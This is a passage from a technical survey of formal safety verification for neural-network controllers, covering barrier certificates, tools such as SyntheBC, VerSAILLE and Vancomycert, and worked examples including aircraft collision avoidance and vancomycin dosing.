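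This encoding also covers both slopes of ReLU at zero, because the four constraints allow both t = 0 and t = 1 when p = 0. This makes it safer than its theory, in which Zhao and colleagues define the slope at zero as 0, a choice that can hide a violation. With a fixed controller, the encoding covers the gradient of every activation region that contains the state, so it can cause false alarms but does not miss a violation.

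Gurobi does not need to find the exact minimum. It reports the best value found so far and a bound on the relative distance between that value and the true minimum. If the bound is below 1, the best value and the true minimum have the same sign. For example, if the best value is 0.3 and the bound is 0.8, the true minimum is at least 0.06.

SyntheBC found barriers for 10 of 11 test systems, always with hidden layers of 20 and 16 neurons. The earlier tool based on iSAT3 and Bent-ReLU networks succeeded on four, and sum-of-squares programs on five. The table shows some of the continuous systems. Its times cover only verification for the first two tools, but the whole search for sum-of-squares programs.

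| System | State variables | SyntheBC | iSAT3 tool | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 2 | 4.6 s | 465 s | failed |
| Exponential and sine terms | 2 | 10.4 s | 45 s | 1.4 s |
| Polynomial | 3 | 6.1 s | 1,050 s | failed |
| HIV transmission | 3 | failed | failed | 0.8 s |
| Polynomial | 7 | 5.2 s | over 24 h | 7.1 s |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 4.2 s | failed | failed |

The quadcopter result stands out because methods that divide the state space become very slow well before 12 dimensions. A mixed-integer solver can branch on neurons instead, and this barrier has only 36 of them. Verifying larger barriers could be much slower.

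However, these are not strict proofs. The soundness argument assumes that two piecewise linear functions enclose each nonlinear function. In practice, SyntheBC uses Gurobi's automatic approximation, which limits the error but does not by itself enclose the function. A rigorous check would need a margin larger than any error this approximation could cause, but SyntheBC uses no margin.

One of its ten successes shows why this matters. The system is

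dx1/dt = x1·(x1 + x2 + 1)
dx2/dt = x2·(x1 + x2 + 1),

the initial set is the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 0.5 around (−0.5, −0.5). The velocity is always a multiple of the state, so every trajectory runs along a straight line through the origin. States just below and to the left of the origin move into the disc. The origin is an initial state, so b cannot be negative there. It cannot be positive either, because then b would also be positive at some of the nearby states that move into the disc. Every valid barrier must therefore be exactly zero at the origin.

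The function b(x) = x1 + x2 meets this requirement and proves the system safe. Its Lie derivative is (x1 + x2 + 1)·b(x), which is zero along the whole boundary, as it is for the Darboux polynomial. A trained network would output exactly zero at the origin only by chance, so SyntheBC probably accepted a violation too small for Gurobi to detect. Any method that requires a margin has to fail on this system, though Zhao and colleagues present the other two methods' failure as evidence that their tool is more capable. When they shrank the initial set to a quarter of its size, all three methods succeeded.

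*Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems Using Neural Networks* (Zhao, Chen and Zhao, 2022) presents a follow-up tool, NetBC, which synthesises neural barriers for systems controlled by a neural network. A ReLU controller suits a mixed-integer encoding because its neurons need the same four constraints.

### Discrete time: the barrier at the next state

As explained earlier, any input-output verifier can check a barrier in discrete time if a network F computes the next state. A violation is a state with

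b(x) ≥ 0 and b(F(x)) < 0.

If the next state is 0.9·x, the diamond gives

b(0.9·x) = 1 − 0.9·(|x1| + |x2|) = 0.1 + 0.9·b(x).

Starting anywhere in the safe set, b is therefore at least 0.1 after one step.

The result applies to the real system only if F is accurate enough. Suppose each coordinate of the real next state differs from F(x) by at most e. Then |x1| + |x2| can exceed its predicted value by up to 2e, and b can be lower by the same amount. The proof works only if 0.1 − 2e ≥ 0, or e ≤ 0.05. With e = 0.06, for example, the state (1, 0) can move to (0.96, 0.06), where b is −0.02.

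More state variables make the requirement stricter. The same kind of barrier in six dimensions, 1 − |x1| − … − |x6|, allows an error of only 0.1/6, or about 0.017, per coordinate. But the model has to be this accurate only near the boundary. At a state with value b(x), the diamond allows an error of (0.1 + 0.9·b(x))/2, which is 0.5 at the origin. A verifier that bounds the error separately in each part of the state space can therefore accept a model that it would reject using a single worst-case bound.

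Measuring the error at sampled states does not bound it between them, just as checking a barrier condition at samples does not prove it. One way to prove a bound is to divide the state space into cells and limit how fast the error can change. Suppose the error is at most 0.01 at the centre of each cell and changes no faster than the state does. Then it is at most 0.03 throughout a cell of half-width 0.02, which the diamond can absorb. Covering the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] takes 2,500 such cells, but covering a six-dimensional box of the same width takes about 16 billion. Combining Taylor bounds on the dynamics with linear bounds on the network can allow larger cells.

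The time step adds a second error if the real system is continuous. For dx/dt = −x and a step of 0.1, the simple approximation x + 0.1·(−x) gives 0.9·x, but the exact next state is about 0.905·x. The difference is at most 0.005 per coordinate on the diamond, well below the tolerance of 0.05. Halving the step cuts this error to about a quarter but only halves the tolerance, to 0.025, so shorter steps help. The error from training the network does not automatically shrink with the step. The proof must also cover what the state does between steps.

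### Random disturbances

If the disturbance is random and unbounded, no proof can rule out failure, but a barrier can bound the probability of failure. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti train neural barriers to provide such a bound in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, and certify them with bound propagation and linear programming.

One common form of the conditions requires b to be at most 1 everywhere, at least 1 − η on the initial set and at most 0 on the unsafe set. It also requires that, from any safe state x, the expected value of b after one step is at least b(x) − β. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is then at most η + N·β.

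For the diamond, suppose the next state is 0.9·x plus random noise, and the expected sum of the noise's absolute values is 0.001. Then β = 0.001. If the system starts where |x1| + |x2| ≤ 0.1, then η = 0.1, and the probability of leaving the diamond within 100 steps is at most 0.1 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.2. The bound grows with the number of steps and is uninformative from step 900, when it reaches 1.

The hard part is computing the expected value of a network's output. Linear bounds help because the expectation of a linear function is easy to calculate. A verifier can divide the range of the noise into pieces. For each piece, it needs only the probability that the noise falls there and the average value of the noise within that piece.

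### Dividing the check between two tools

When only the controller is a network, verifiers may not accept even the simple update x⁺ = x + 0.1·k(x). Zhou and Tripakis tried to merge the controller and this update into a single network, but the verifiers available to them did not support adding a network's input to its output. (A ReLU network can carry its input forward using x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which adds two neurons per state variable to each layer.) They therefore used the two-tool method described earlier, in which a network verifier bounds the controller's output on each box of states and Z3 checks the next states.

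The Z3 query must pair each output range with its box. A controller may be safe because it turns left in one place and right in another, and a single range for all states would not record where it makes each turn.

In the test, a controller moves an object through a two-dimensional maze, and the candidate invariant set is a rectangle. For a controller with two layers of 1,024 neurons, the method finished in under two seconds, after 38 splits, 153 queries to the network verifier and 191 to Z3. A second version of the maze scales each movement by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. With a controller of the same size, this version took 102 splits and about five seconds. The method also refuted one candidate in 2.2 seconds by finding a box of states that all leave the rectangle.

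The user must supply the candidate set as a union of boxes. The rectangle worked for almost every controller in this experiment, but systems in which position and speed interact often have invariant sets with slanted or curved boundaries.

### A known invariant and a static property: VerSAILLE

For some systems, engineers already know an invariant set, so nobody has to train a barrier. Suppose a car approaches the car in front at relative speed v from a distance d, and can brake at a rate of up to B. It can still stop in time if d ≥ v²/(2B), so b(d, v) = d − v²/(2B) is a barrier. A controller that chooses a relative acceleration a every T seconds is safe if the same inequality holds at the end of the interval:

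d − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)²/(2B).

This assumes that the car is still approaching at that point. With B = 5 m/s², T = 0.1 s, v = 10 m/s and d = 11 m, keeping the speed constant just satisfies the inequality, but an acceleration of 2 m/s² violates it. The inequality relates the network's inputs to its output and contains no differential equation or gradient.

Teuber and colleagues turn this idea into a general method, VerSAILLE:

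1. The user starts from a control envelope, a rule that says which actions are permitted in each state. Somebody has already proved in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations, that any controller obeying the rule is safe for unlimited time.
2. An existing technique, ModelPlex, converts the envelope into a formula about the current state and the chosen action.
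3. A network verifier searches the proved invariant set for a state in which the network's action violates the formula.
4. If there is no such state, the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network.

The formula usually contains polynomials and many nested cases, so step 3 uses Mosaic, described earlier, to turn the polynomial constraints into linear queries. Mosaic groups cases that share an input region so the verifier does not analyse the same region repeatedly. This produced about 19,000 queries for the aircraft example below, whereas simply expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion. The network is affine in the activation region around each possible counterexample, so the exact SMT check there has only the network's inputs as variables.

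Teuber and colleagues applied the method to collision avoidance networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons and is used after one particular previous advisory. The table shows the results for an intruder in level flight.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | proved | 0.35 h | none |
| Do not descend | proved | 0.28 h | none |
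| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | refuted | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | refuted | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Four stronger advisories | refuted | 3.7 to 4.9 h each | 5,259 to 11,323 each |

In one counterexample, the network issues a climb advisory and then a descend advisory, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The linear queries alone gave false alarms for "do not climb", and only the exact check completed the proof. The two positive results do not cover the "clear of conflict" advisory. A partial search also found counterexamples for both networks when the intruder was not flying level.

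In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in gusts of wind. The network performed very well on average, but they proved it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

VerSAILLE needs a proved envelope, and such envelopes exist for only a few well-studied systems. The network must also satisfy the envelope in every state of the invariant set, and standard training does not optimize for this. Teuber and colleagues suggest that Mosaic could also check neural barriers, since these need nonlinear queries too, but they had not tried it.

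### A dosing controller: Vancomycert

When the static property is linear, an ordinary verifier is enough. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verify a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too high a concentration in the blood can damage the kidneys, so the concentration must never exceed a limit C_safe.

In their model, a dose D raises the concentration after a time t by

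C(D, t) = D·k_a/(V(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)),

where k_a and k_e describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is a volume that depends on the patient. The formula is nonlinear in t, but the peak always occurs at the same time, t = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e), and its height is proportional to the dose. Write κ·D for this height. If c is the current concentration and N(c) is the dose the network chooses, it is enough to prove

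c + κ·N(c) ≤ C_safe for every c between 0 and C_safe.

This is linear in c and N(c). For example, with k_a = 1 and k_e = 0.1 per hour, κ is about 0.774/V. A patient with V = 50 litres, a current concentration of 12 mg/l and a limit of 20 mg/l could receive at most 517 mg.

The property extends by induction to any number of doses, provided the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak. The contributions of all earlier doses are then falling when the next dose is due, so the total can rise above its current value c only through the new dose, which adds at most κ·N(c).

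Sirman and colleagues carry out the induction in the proof assistant Rocq and check the linear property with Marabou. The Vehicle language generates the input for both tools from one specification. The network has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 neurons, and its other inputs are temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The Rocq proof covers all patients. Marabou checks the property for all permitted values of the network's inputs, but each query fixes k_a, k_e and V, so Marabou has to repeat the check for each new set of these constants.

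Two details of the formalisation reduce what the theorem guarantees. The total concentration is a sum over the doses the controller has given, so it leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start. The same argument would cover that drug if its concentration only falls over time, but the published theorem does not include it. Marabou also has trouble with one type of inequality that the specification needs, so Sirman and colleagues require the network to choose a negligible dose whenever the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and treat that dose as zero.

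Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, with no proof to check, so a bug in Marabou would invalidate the whole result. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. The safety property does not ensure good treatment, since a network that always recommended a dose close to zero would satisfy it.
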